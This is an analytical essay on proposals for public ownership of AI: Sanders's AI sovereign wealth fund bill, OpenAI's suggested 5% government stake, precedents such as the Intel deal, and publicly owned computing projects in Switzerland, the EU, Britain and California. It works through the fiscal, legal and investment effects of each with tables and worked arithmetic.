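*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, bases its estimate on June 2026 share prices. The figure looks plausible. Judging by the size of the Norwegian fund's stake, half of Nvidia was worth about $2.4 trillion at the end of that month. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic would have added roughly $0.9 trillion. The rest would have to come from other chip makers and from the AI businesses of companies like Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* puts half of the top seven AI companies at only about $2.5 trillion, but half of Nvidia alone was worth nearly that much.

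The bill allows an annual payout of 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion before costs, or about $1,030 for each American. The total is roughly 3% of what Americans earn in wages and salaries. For the payout to match those earnings, the fund would have to be worth around $240 trillion.

The bill only authorises Congress to spend the money, although Sanders's office speaks of a guarantee. Congress would have to approve the payout every year, as Alaska's legislature does with its dividend, and decide how to divide the money between cheques and health care, education or housing.

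Axios asks whether a levy on shares would hurt the ordinary savers it is meant to help. If the whole $7 trillion loss fell on American households in proportion to their holdings of listed shares, people in the poorest half of the population would each lose about $410 once, and those in the next 40% about $3,100. An annual payment of $1,030 would put the poorest half ahead within months and the next group ahead after about three years. These figures leave out traditional pension funds, whose losses would fall partly on employers and taxpayers, and assume that the government could find the cash for the payments.

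### Where the cash would come from

The levy gives the fund shares, and shares produce cash only if the company pays a dividend or the owner sells. Young AI companies normally pay no dividends, and large American companies as a group have recently paid a little over 1% of their market value. This is what a $7 trillion fund would receive:

| Average dividend, as a percentage of share value | Cash to the fund per year | Per American |
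|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $35 billion | $100 |
| 1% | $70 billion | $210 |
| 2% | $140 billion | $410 |
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,030 |

The fund could use its votes to demand higher dividends. But private shareholders would receive as much as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. That is more than the projected $600 billion or so of AI investment in the United States in 2026.

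The alternative is to sell shares. The bill prohibits only payouts that would require a sale, although Axios reports that it prohibits all sales. The commission could perhaps still choose to sell. If it sold 5% of its holdings each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence, which is true for a few years at most.

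They also suggest borrowing against the shares. If the fund borrowed $350 billion a year at 4% interest and used new loans to pay the interest, it would owe about $4.2 trillion after ten years. If the shares had risen only modestly by then, a crash could leave the fund with more debt than assets.

This problem would shrink as AI companies matured and spent less on construction. In a post-labour economy they might earn enormous profits and pay most of them out. But the promised $1,000 is supposed to arrive at the start, when the companies have the least cash to spare.

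### How much would AI have to earn?

Replacing wages would take far more than $1,030 a year. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI must become before the public's share of its profits could pay every American adult $1,000 a month. Those payments would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, or 11% of GDP, roughly nine times the total payout Sanders promises.

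In Nayebi's model, AI makes machines better at the 42% of tasks they can do, and no new kinds of job appear. Let $\gamma$ be the productivity of AI on those tasks, compared with older machines. As $\gamma$ rises, so does capital's share of income. Operating costs use up a fraction $c$ of that income, and the public receives a fraction $\Theta$ of the remainder, through taxes or ownership. With Nayebi's estimates for the other quantities, the income pays for the UBI once $\gamma$ reaches

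$$\gamma^* \approx \left(\frac{0.11}{0.14\,\Theta\,(1-c)}\right)^{0.66}$$

Nayebi takes the current public share to be 14.5%, the average effective rate of American corporate tax, and concludes that AI needs to be only five or six times as productive as older automation. The last column of this table checks that result, assuming that operating costs take half of capital income:

| Public share | AI productivity needed | Capital income needed, as a share of GDP |
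|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (today's tax) | 4.8 times | 152% |
| 33% | 2.8 times | 66% |
| 50% (Sanders's bill) | 2.1 times | 44% |

The first row is impossible, because capital cannot earn more than the whole economy produces. Nayebi's formula has no such limit, so the headline result is wrong. At these costs, the public share would have to be at least 22% even if capital earned everything.

This makes ownership more important than Nayebi suggests. But for the 50% row to hold, AI would have to generate profits of 22% of GDP after costs, well above what all American corporations earn today, and the fund would have to pay out its entire half. Some of those profits would also go to companies that only use AI, in which Sanders's fund would own nothing.

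Nayebi also finds that a UBI becomes affordable sooner if a few companies dominate AI, because they can charge more. The commission would have to promote competition, which lowers prices for everyone but also shrinks the dividend.

### Tax or seizure?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without "just compensation". In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that shares are property and that taking half of them is confiscation, whatever Sanders calls it. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken property by requiring a landlord to allow a small cable box on a roof. Somin adds that if the government could avoid paying compensation by relabelling a taking, it could take a house by calling it a tax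 payable in land-use rights.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the power to tax has always allowed the government to take property without compensation, and that the government need not collect taxes in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax on oyster packers that the state collected in shells, which it used to rebuild oyster beds. They also point out that issuing new shares does not confiscate anyone's existing shares. The bill follows this advice by requiring new shares.

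The oyster case helps less than Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest. Owning shells gave Maryland no say in how the packers ran their business, whereas Sanders wants the shares largely because they carry control. Oyster shells are also much alike, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that the main hurdle is whether courts would treat shares as interchangeable in the same way, which nobody has tested. Listed shares might qualify, but shares in a private company like OpenAI are much harder to value or exchange.

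The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. The bill calls its levy an excise, which is exempt, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that in economic effect it looks more like a property tax. If courts treated the levy as a direct tax, Mississippi, with under 1% of the population and hardly any AI companies, would owe about $60 billion.

The levy would probably fail in court in its present form, mostly because of the votes and board seats. A smaller levy of non-voting shares in listed companies would have a better chance. If the courts ruled the levy a taking, the government would owe the owners about $7 trillion for their shares, roughly what it spends in a year.

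Sanders's defenders also make a fairness argument, separate from the legal one. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict that their products will destroy millions of jobs can hardly complain if the public takes part of the companies. This is a reasonable answer to those executives, but not to investors who never made such a prediction.

### The effect on investment

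Many critics expect the bill to drive investors away. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, attacked the plan in early June, according to Fortune (2026). WinBuzzer's *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill* (2026) reports that others in the start-up sector called the plan hostile. The Hoover Institution warns that companies may invest less or move, and that a fund could shrink the wealth it is meant to share.

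The rule on later share issues gives these warnings a lot of force. Suppose a company worth $V$ wants to raise $I$ for a project that would add $W$ to its value. It sells new shares to investors and gives the fund an equal number, so the fund still owns half of the company. The new investors must receive shares worth $I$. The old private owners gain only if

$$\frac{V+W}{2} - I > \frac{V}{2}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad W > 2I$$

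A project would therefore have to be worth at least twice what it cost. A $10 billion data centre that added $15 billion of value would normally earn its owners $5 billion. Under the bill, the private owners would lose $2.5 billion and the fund would gain $7.5 billion. Anthropic sold almost $120 billion of shares in November, and the bill would have required it to give the fund an equal number for free.

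A company that paid for the data centre with its own profits or a loan would escape this, because the fund would then bear half the cost. So the bill would do little harm to Nvidia, which has large profits. Start-ups have neither profits nor easy credit, and their investors would know that half of any success would go to the government. In the earlier example of ten laboratories and one success, the investors would be left with $60 billion of their $100 billion. The $200 million threshold makes this worse, because a company worth $4 billion could cross it by selling a few more subscriptions and lose half its value.

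Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that investors would put less money into AI, but they expect the effect to be bearable because enthusiasm for AI shares is so strong. Some critics also exaggerate the harm. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* describes the Act as fatal to American leadership in technology, though the levy would leave Nvidia able to build as before. The damage to new companies, however, would be serious and mostly unnecessary. Congress could drop the rule on later share issues, or let the fund pay for its half as any other investor would. In Anthropic's case that would have cost about $60 billion, so the fund would need cash here too.

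### The referee with a stake in the game

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the government could not remain neutral. In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund* (DeHaven, 2026), he points out that the government already regulates AI companies, buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them. He compares it to a referee in a basketball final with money in one of the teams.

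The government already has a financial interest in company profits through the 21% tax, and the bill would nearly triple it. Of every $100 of profit, the government would take $21 in tax and own half of the remaining $79, a total of $60.50. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion, equal to two years of payouts, so people who relied on their cheques would have a reason to oppose the rule. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) makes much the same point from a sympathetic position, and prefers other ways to reach Sanders's goals.

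Matt Bruenig, who runs a small left-wing think tank and has argued for an American public wealth fund for years, defends the policy in Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026). He gives three reasons for it: AI companies should pay for the human work they trained on, voting shares would let the government steer the companies, and the public would get dividends or money for the welfare state. He finds none of the objections compelling, whether from people who doubt AI or from opponents of public ownership.

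Bruenig's second reason is the best reply to DeHaven. A regulator has to pass a rule and then find out whether companies obey it, whereas a director can see the plans and stop a dangerous project beforehand. The commission would also have no duty to maximise profits, but whether that helps depends on who sits on it. Baker, a left-wing economist who admires Sanders, nevertheless argues in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Trump's conduct in office shows why the federal government should not be involved in running companies. Somin similarly asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want someone like Trump to control the AI industry.

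Bruenig's first and third reasons don't require voting shares. A fund with non-voting shares would collect the same dividends, and it would be easier to defend in court and less useful to a bad president. But it would give up the power to slow AI down, which Sanders regards as one of the bill's main purposes.

### Control of rival companies and of what AI says

The American Action Forum raises a problem with owning half of every competitor. American law forbids one person from serving as a director of two rival companies, but the commission would place representatives with the same instructions on all the boards. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies, though this ban would be hard to enforce.

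Index funds also own shares in rivals, but only a few percent of each. A fund with half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic gains nothing when one takes customers from the other by cutting prices. If customers paid the two companies $10 billion less for the same services, the fund would lose $5 billion.

Libertarians worry more about control over speech. Hundreds of millions of people ask AI models about politics, medicine and the news, and a commission that could choose directors could influence the answers. It could also stop research that a government disliked. The bill requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter but doesn't prohibit it from using them to influence models' answers.

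The First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government, might not fill the gap. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the amendment binds Amtrak, the national passenger railway, because Congress created Amtrak and the government appoints most of its directors. Congress did not create OpenAI, so a court might well treat it as a private company even with government directors. The commission would be a public body, but a user could rarely show that the commission's influence in a boardroom had changed a particular answer. An explicit ban on interfering with lawful content would be a simple improvement.

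### If the shares are overpriced

The Congressional Research Service described American share prices in August 2026 as historically high. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the loss, not the federal government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but the payout is a percentage of the fund's value, so the public would lose income. Technology shares on the Nasdaq fell by almost 80% between 2000 and 2002, and a similar fall would cut the $1,030 payout to about $230.

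Sanders's fund would be much riskier than Norway's, because it would hold only AI companies and could not easily sell its shares. But if AI disappointed and the fund shrank, most people would still have their jobs and need the fund less. A broader fund would protect them better mainly if AI replaced workers but competition left AI companies with little profit.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate had not voted on the bill by early December 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which a senator would have to reintroduce it.

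Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) claim in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that public co-ownership of AI now has bipartisan support. The general idea does, and Trump and Vance have both welcomed it in some form, but a compulsory levy does not. The White House has been discussing stakes that companies would hand over by agreement.

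## Government stakes by agreement: OpenAI's proposed fund and the Intel deal

A company that gives the government shares by agreement cannot claim that the government took them, so this route avoids the constitutional dispute over Sanders's compulsory levy. But the company also decides how much to give and may expect something in return. People in and around the AI industry have proposed such arrangements since 2020, and the amounts have shrunk as the talks have come closer to a deal.

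### The windfall clause

In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by an AI company to donate part of its profits if they became enormous. Their report for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, suggested a threshold of at least 1% of the world's economic output. That is now about $1.2 trillion a year, several times the largest profit any company has made.

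A company that had promised half of its earnings above the threshold and then earned $2 trillion would owe $400 billion, or about $50 for every person on Earth. The promise costs little to make because the company will probably never have to keep it, and companies can sign before anyone knows which of them will win. It might also make them race less intensely, since winning would be worth less to each. But several very large companies could all stay below the threshold. If four companies each earned 0.9% of world output, they would together earn 3.6% of it and owe nothing.

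OpenAI had already made a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned anything above that to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead. Those shares are worth a great deal, but the episode suggests that a company may want to renegotiate a promise about distant profits once those profits seem closer.

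### Altman's American Equity Fund

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a much larger scheme in a March 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Altman (2021) wanted to tax companies above a certain size 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares, and to tax privately held land at the same rate in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute the proceeds to every citizen over 18. Payment would have been compulsory, including for Altman's own company.

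Altman estimated that American companies were worth $50 trillion and land $30 trillion, that both would double in ten years, and that the tax would lower their value by 15%. The yearly payment to each of 250 million adults would then be

$$\frac{0.025\times 0.85\times(\$100\text{ trillion}+\$60\text{ trillion})}{250\text{ million}}\approx \$13{,}600$$

which matches Altman's figure of about $13,500. Only the land tax raises cash, however. About $5,100 of each payment would be money and $8,500 would be shares, which many people would have to sell to pay their bills.

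Under Altman's levy, a company would issue new shares worth 2.5% of its value each year, so its original owners' stake would fall to half after about 28 years. The Swedish unions' plan would have taken 35 years at a 10% return on equity. Altman's levy would also reach companies that make a loss. The Swedish funds could never sell their shares, while citizens under Altman's plan could sell theirs at once. He would have banned them only from selling or borrowing against future payments. Anyone who sold their shares would get new ones the next year, which is a good answer to the problem with Russia's vouchers.

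Altman saw that the tax would give companies a reason to pay out money they could have invested. A company that pays $10 billion to its shareholders lowers its market value by about that amount and saves $250 million of tax every year afterwards. He wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, so that voters could not keep raising it. In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the tax economist William Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but worried that if the state taxed only companies and land, people would move their money into gold, art and yachts. Altman said in the same discussion that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

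### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy document that called for a Public Wealth Fund. According to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would hold diversified, long-term assets in both AI companies and the many firms that adopt AI. It would give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments, and could pay its returns to them directly. The passage is vague about where the money would come from. Policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to "seed" the fund, and the passage does not mention the 2.5% tax. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory", and the company had received more than 400 responses by June.

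The plan's best feature is the breadth of its holdings, since nobody knows which companies will end up earning the rents from AI. But a fund that started with donated OpenAI shares would be invested in only one company and would have to sell those shares to buy anything else. Selling a large block is difficult while OpenAI remains unlisted.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that Altman first raised the idea in 2025 and that the two sides had been talking for more than a year. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times reported at the start of July 2026, citing its sources, that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same share into a fund modelled on Alaska's. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes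 the talks as very preliminary and says the shares could instead go into Trump Accounts for children.

President Trump had already welcomed the idea. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 June he told reporters the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and make the public "a partnership in this revolution". Asked about Sanders, Trump said his voters and the senator's were not far apart on economics. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman had asked to see Sanders that same week. He told the senator that he too wanted the public to own part of AI companies, but could not support a 50% stake. Sanders's staff said the two did not agree on the main points, including a stake large enough to give the public a say. Later in June, Trump said a stake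 would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out", although Trump had named it. Anthropic later promised 5% of its shares to its own Public Benefit Fund, the same percentage Altman suggested, but Anthropic's leaders would control them, not the government.

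The Congressional Research Service noted at the end of August that the White House had released no details of any AI stake as of July. There seems to have been no agreement by early December.

### What 5% would pay

The first two columns of this table use OpenAI's March valuation and the higher valuation at which it has reportedly sought new funding. The last column assumes that Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, also gave 5%, with Anthropic valued at its offer price and Alphabet at its June market value.

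| | OpenAI at $852 billion | OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | OpenAI ($852 billion), Anthropic and Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a 5% stake | $42.6 billion | $62.5 billion | about $310 billion |
| Per American, if divided once | $125 | $184 | about $910 |
| Per American each year, 3% payout | $4 | $6 | $27 |
| Per American each year, 5% payout | $6 | $9 | $46 |

Alphabet accounts for more than two thirds of the last column, so whether Google took part would matter more to the public than anything OpenAI decided. OpenAI would have to be worth about $227 trillion, nearly twice the world's annual output, for its 5% alone to pay each American $1,000 a year at a 3% payout. A one-off 5% is also much less than Altman proposed in 2021, since his tax would have collected that much in two years.

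If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, all its owners would give up value in proportion to their holdings. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity with a stake of about 22%, would bear about $9 billion of the $42.6 billion.

### How the government came to own a tenth of Intel

The closest American precedent is the government's stake in Intel, a struggling chip maker. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion for companies that build semiconductor factories in the United States, and the Biden administration promised Intel some of that money as grants. In August 2025 the Trump administration decided that Intel would have to give the government shares in exchange for the grants it had not yet received.

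The government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, which gave it 9.9% of Intel. The money came from $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that had been awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for making secure chips for the military. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the government paid about 17% less than the market price. It also received a warrant (a right to buy more shares at a fixed price) for another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its factories.

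Intel's other shareholders got a poor deal on paper. They had expected the company to receive the grants without giving up any equity, but it issued shares for the money at below the market price. Taxpayers did better than they would have under a plain grant, which would have given them no shares.

The stake gave the government little formal power. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has helped the company in other ways. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast hosted by Patterson and Mallaby, cites a New York Times report that Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips.

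By July 2026 the government's Intel stake was worth about five times what it had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). The stake was then worth roughly $44 billion, slightly more than 5% of OpenAI would be worth. Chip shares in general had risen sharply, but Mallaby points out that Intel's had risen far more than the industry's main index. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from Lutnick's phone calls.

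No American has received any of this gain. The Commerce Department holds the shares, Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024, and Mallaby doubts the government will sell. Divided equally, the stake would be worth about $130 a person. The CHIPS Act was also supposed to create jobs, but Mallaby says Intel has cut about 15% of its workforce since the deal.

### US Steel and China

The government can also gain control over some of a company's decisions without a share of its profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for $14.9 billion in June 2025, the Trump administration made its approval conditional on a "golden share". This single share pays no dividend, but it lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop work at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected.

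China uses ownership in a similar way on a larger scale. Its state-backed venture funds have invested in AI companies for more than a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service, often in return for a say in decisions. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought only 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Any profits go back to the funds and the state agencies behind them, and citizens do not receive a dividend.

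| Arrangement | Claim on profits | Say in decisions | Cash paid to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% | Almost none on paper | None |
| US Steel | None | Veto over listed decisions | None |
| Chinese state-backed funds | Varies, sometimes 1% | Often directors or special rights | None |
| OpenAI's 5% idea | 5% | Not settled | A yearly dividend, as in Alaska |

OpenAI's idea is the only one of the four that would pay citizens anything, and the only one that does not exist yet. The investor Scott Stanford complains in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* that all the current American proposals end with the government holding the shares.

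### No law creates a fund

Intel's deal could draw on money that Congress had approved, but AI developers have received no comparable grants that the government could convert into shares. Trump signed an executive order in February 2025 calling for a sovereign wealth fund, but an order cannot appropriate money or set up a permanent fund with its own payouts. American Action Forum's *AI* lists what Congress would have to decide: which agency could accept and hold the shares, how the fund would invest, when it could sell, and what would happen to the proceeds.

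Payment is the hardest of these. Money that a federal agency receives normally goes into the Treasury's general account, and the Constitution allows the government to spend it only if Congress approves. So if OpenAI gave the Commerce Department a 5% stake under current law, any dividends would go into the general federal budget. The Treasury accepts gifts of listed shares for Trump Accounts, which could get shares to children without a new law, but OpenAI is not listed.

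Even the existing stakes have a weak legal basis. By July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations had counted 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion across several agencies. Sandler, a Harvard researcher, argues in *State Capitalism in America* that most of the early ones lacked a sound basis in law because the departments had no explicit authority to buy shares in listed companies. MP Materials, a rare-earth miner in which the Defense Department invested $400 million, warned its shareholders that a court or Congress might find the deal unauthorised. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel deal argue that only Congress can make the government part-owner of a public company. A House bill would give the executive branch a legal framework for such investments, but Patterson did not expect Congress to act before the end of 2026.

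After the 2008 financial crisis, the federal government held about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors. Congress had authorised the rescue, and the government had sold its shares in both companies by the end of 2013. Congress has never passed the kind of law that a fund would need to hold AI shares permanently.

### Would the government regulate its own company softly?

Axios warned that a stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to restrict an OpenAI model. The added interest would be small, because a 5% stake would give the government only about $4 of every $100 of profit, on top of the $21 it already takes in tax. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public's stake would lose about $4.3 billion, or $13 a person. The 50% stake Sanders proposed would create a much stronger conflict of interest.

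The people involved are a better reason to worry. TechSpot reports that Altman raised public ownership with Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In the same period, OpenAI was waiting for permission to release its GPT-5.6 models widely, after the administration pressed it to start with selected partners. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told CNBC he had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent in the weeks before the release. OpenAI got its approval about a week after news of the 5% offer came out. Anthropic, which was not offering the government a stake, briefly had to disable two models when the Commerce Department imposed export controls.

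None of this shows that the offer was traded for the approval. The talks about a stake had begun a year earlier, OpenAI says it made many changes at the officials' request, and the government may have had good reasons for treating the two companies differently. But outsiders cannot tell whether there was a trade, because the same officials handled both the offer and the approval. Norway avoids most of this problem by having its central bank manage the fund, separately from the ministries that regulate companies. An American fund could easily do the same.

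### What the donors get

Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a "political move" to win the administration's favour. Mallaby suspects a financial motive. OpenAI is losing money and wants to sell shares to the public, and investors would take a government stake as a sign that Washington will help it win contracts.

The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a company gives away 5% of itself, its existing owners keep 95%, and they are no worse off if its value rises by a fraction $g$ such that

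$$0.95\,(1+g)\geq 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad g\geq 5.3\%$$

For OpenAI, that is about $45 billion. A few large government contracts, a faster approval process or more confident investors might be worth that much. Intel's owners gave up nearly a tenth of their company and still ended up much richer, perhaps partly because the commerce secretary was finding customers for Intel. A donation can be a good investment for the donor and still pay the public something, but rivals without the same political connections would then bear the cost. The American Action Forum expects businesses to start choosing AI suppliers for their connections instead of their products.

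Altman's suggestion that every leading developer give a 5% stake would weaken this advantage, since no large company would stand out for giving one. The suggestion would not help a start-up whose shares are worth too little to offer.

### The case for public stakes

Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker, of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, defend public shareholding but criticise the Trump administration for demanding its Intel shares with hardly any public debate. They think the central question is whether the public gets any say in how a few companies change work, public debate and much else. They note that other rich countries hold shares in large companies without becoming dictatorships, citing Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, and argue that public owners there have limited the movement of jobs abroad.

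This is a good answer to critics who call any public stake communism, but it supports a different kind of stake from the one OpenAI has discussed. The German state of Lower Saxony can influence Volkswagen because it holds 20% of the votes and a special law lets a holder of that size block major decisions. A 5% stake in OpenAI would carry no such power, whatever its voting terms, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. If the aim is a public voice, a golden share with vetoes over a short list of decisions, such as releasing a model that has failed a safety test, would do more than 5% of the profits. But whoever was president would control those vetoes unless Congress gave them to somebody else.

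## Publicly owned computing and AI models

A government can also build data centres and train AI models itself, instead of holding shares in the companies that do. It can then decide who uses them and at what price. Several governments have started such projects, most of them small. In the largest, private companies would own most of the machines.

### Switzerland's supercomputer and its model

Switzerland has gone furthest, because public institutions there own both the computer and the model. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, a unit of the university ETH Zurich, runs the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. The centre's director told Computer Weekly that the federal government pays for most of it. Alps cost about 100 million Swiss francs (roughly $125 million) to build, according to Wikipedia's *Alps (supercomputer)*, and the director estimated that running it costs 15 to 20 million francs,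 presumably each year (Euronews, 2024).

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main part of Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips. In 2025 engineers used up to 4,096 of them to train Apertus, a language model that ETH Zurich developed with EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne. Training the largest version took about three months and 6 million chip-hours, roughly 6% of what Alps can supply in a year. Renting that much computing at $3 per chip-hour would have cost $18 million. The developers' technical report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates that the training used $6.74\times10^{24}$ operations, about two thirds of the threshold in Sanders's bill.

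Anyone may download Apertus and use it commercially for free, and the developers publish the training data and code. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with it on its own systems, and an online newspaper in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded it more than four million times by September 2026, though its community manager knew of only about 70 outside deployments.

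Apertus is much weaker than the best commercial models. An engineer at a Ticino company that uses it told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, found that version 1.5, released in July 2026, gave more useful answers but still strayed too often from its sources. Liip had not yet used that version for clients. One of the project's leaders says in CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre's announcement, that Apertus is not meant to compete with frontier models.

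### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four sites would each have at least 75,000 advanced chips and the other three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. The budget is about €30 billion, of which governments would provide up to €10 billion.

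The public would own little of the EU's AI gigafactories. Consortia led by private companies will build and run the sites, and governments will commit in advance to buying computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that member states must at least match them. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, concludes that the scheme looks more like a subsidy for private firms than a public resource. However, some consortia have public members, such as Spain's, which includes the national and Catalan governments alongside Banco Santander and Telefónica.

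Most of the public money is also uncertain. The EU has committed only about €1 billion, for a first phase in which the sites would start with a third to a half of their planned chips. The rest depends on the EU's budget after 2027, which member states have not yet agreed.

The call for bids opened in July 2026 and was due to close on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission, having received no bids, extended the deadline to 3 December. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders rarely submit three weeks early. But the deadline has since moved again, to February 2027 for the smaller sites, so that governments have time to approve their budgets, and to 30 December for the larger ones, to give bidders more time.

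### Britain and California

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and small companies time on national supercomputers, and the government has announced £1 billion to expand the programme's capacity twentyfold. The largest of these machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips of the same type as Alps. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, launched in April 2026, invests in start-ups. According to Wales247, it also offers grants of £1 million to £9 million and up to a million chip-hours on the public machines. A million chip-hours is about a week of Isambard-AI's full capacity, or a sixth of what Apertus needed.

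California has passed a law to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but has not built it. The 2025 act set up a consortium to design the cluster, which would belong to the University of California if possible, and requires a report by 1 January 2027. But the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said in May 2026 that the state could not appoint the consortium's 14 members until the legislature provided money. In August the State of California's official record, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still listed no report.

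### Compared with private builders

The table compares these projects with the large American technology companies. The last column shows how long those companies took in 2025 to spend as much as each project's total budget.

| Project | Owner | Main users | Budget | Advanced AI chips | Equivalent private spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | ETH Zurich | Researchers, the weather service | $0.1 billion to build | 10,752 | 3 hours |
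| Sovereign AI fund, UK | The state | Start-ups | $0.7 billion | None of its own | 14 hours |
| AI Research Resource expansion, UK | Public bodies | Researchers, small firms | $1.3 billion | About 5,400 in the largest machine today | 28 hours |
| CalCompute, California | University of California, if built | Researchers and others | None yet | None | None |
| EU gigafactories | Mostly private consortia | Companies, researchers, public bodies | $35 billion over several years | 600,000 planned | 1 month |
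| Large US technology companies | Shareholders | Their customers and their own products | $420 billion in 2025 | About 7 million | 1 year |

The figure of 7 million chips is a rough estimate that assumes the companies pay as much per chip, including buildings and power, as the EU plans to. Even if it is wrong by a factor of three, the public projects are tiny in comparison. To own a large part of a country's AI capacity, a government would have to spend far more or buy existing data centres.

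### Byrne's AI dividend fund

In *A Piece of the Machine*, Liam Byrne (2026), a Labour member of the British parliament, proposes expanding the Sovereign AI fund into a permanent National AI Dividend Fund. The fund would help pay for data centres that private companies build, and for other AI infrastructure. It would take part of a company's gains for the public wherever public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets had helped to create them.

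Byrne's argument starts from public distrust. In a May 2026 poll by King's College London, 65% of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected everyone to share them fairly. Byrne fears that people who see no benefit will resist data centres, as many Americans now do, and will be slow to use AI at work. Britain would then miss the productivity growth it needs to raise wages. So he presents the fund as part of a "social contract" with the big cloud companies.

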